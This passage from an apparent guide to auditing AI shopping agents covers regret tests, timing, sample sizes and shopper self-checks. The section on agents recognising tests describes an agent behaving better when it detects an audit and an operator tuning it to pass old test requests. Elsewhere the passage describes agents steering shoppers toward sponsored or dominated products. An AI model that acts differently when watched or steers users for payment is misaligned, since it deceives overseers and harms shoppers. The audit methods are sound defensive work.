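Either A or B could be the right choice, so the auditor can't count either as a mistake. But choosing D leaves her at least $14 worse off for any value of an hour of battery life in that range. This assumes she cares only about price and battery life, so the auditor should state that in the brief or keep the other features identical.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* uses a similar calculation to test the agent's questions. A recommendation passes only if the regret would be small for every set of preferences that fits the user's answer. At least one product could pass in 34 of 40 cases after neutral questions, but in only 16 after slanted ones. An agent that often finishes its questions without learning enough to justify any recommendation may be asking the wrong ones.

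### If the products or the model change

Prices, stock and search results can change during an audit. If the auditor tests the sponsored version of a request in the morning and the unsponsored version in the afternoon, a price cut in between could look like steering. Sending the two versions close together, in random order, prevents most of these errors. Saving the product pages lets others check the scores later.

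An operator may also update the model, and Besbes and colleagues found that this can change which products win. Auditors should repeat the tests after known updates and on random dates, since operators don't announce every change. They should reuse some requests so that the results are comparable, and add new ones in case the operator has adjusted the agent to do well on the old ones.

### If the agent recognises the test

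An agent that detects a test may behave better than it does with ordinary shoppers. The operator's software could flag many similar requests from new accounts and treat them differently. The model might also respond to signs of a test in the request itself, such as a tidy list of four invented headphones. If either happens in every trial, repeating the requests won't reveal it.

The auditor can make the requests less conspicuous by spreading them over several weeks at random times, using wording from real shoppers, and sending some from volunteers' own accounts. The auditor can then compare the results with those from an obvious test. If the agent recommends dominated options in 2% of obvious tests and 9% of disguised ones, the 2% figure isn't a good guide to what shoppers get.

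Such a gap wouldn't prove that the operator was cheating. The volunteers' stored memories could have affected the recommendations, or the real wording might be harder for the agent to understand. To narrow this down, the auditor could send the same wording from both kinds of account. No disguise can rule out recognition, but the operator will find it harder to prepare for one that changes from audit to audit.

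### What each result can prove

| Result | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent often picks a dominated option | The agent gives bad advice for this brief | Whether the cause is an error, a quirk, a seller or a payment |
| Changing the order changes the winner | Position affects the choice | Whether anyone exploits this |
| Changing the brand or profile changes the winner | The agent uses information that the brief says shouldn't matter | Whether the operator intended it |
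| Switching a real payment on and off changes the winner | The payment affects the recommendation | Who intended it, and whether other sellers' payments do the same |
| Nothing changes the winner | Any effect is probably too small for this audit to detect | Smaller effects, and effects on other products or dates |

The smaller the sample, the larger the difference an audit can miss. If B wins 25% of 330 trials in both arms, the true difference could still be almost seven percentage points either way. If a failure should never happen and an auditor never sees it in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. For example, an agent that picks no dominated options in 300 such trials probably picks them less than 1% of the time.

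Without the payment test, an auditor may be able to show that an agent serves shoppers badly, but can't tell whether it is steering them because someone paid or has some other fault.

### Checks a shopper can make alone

A single shopper can't send hundreds of requests before buying headphones, so she can't expect to detect subtle steering. But she can often find out whether a recommendation is bad, which matters more to her.

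The most useful check is for the shopper to look for a product that is at least as good as the agent's pick on everything she cares about and has a lower full price, including delivery and any extras she needs. A retailer's own filters can help, since she can set a minimum battery life, for example, and sort by price. If she finds such a product, she doesn't need to know why the agent missed it.

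She can also start a new chat and list her priorities in reverse order. If the winner changes, the agent is probably guessing how much each priority matters, and she can tell it which ones she would give up. Asking for the main drawback of every product may expose one-sided descriptions, because the persuasive chatbot in the bookshop experiment warned mostly about unsponsored books. The neutral table that Maier and colleagues tested also helps, provided the best product is in it.

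Asking another company's agent is a better way to check whether sponsors' payments influenced a ranking than asking the same agent again, since an agent can favour the same sponsor every time. But both agents may use the same catalogue or the same misleading reviews, so their agreement doesn't prove that they found the best product.
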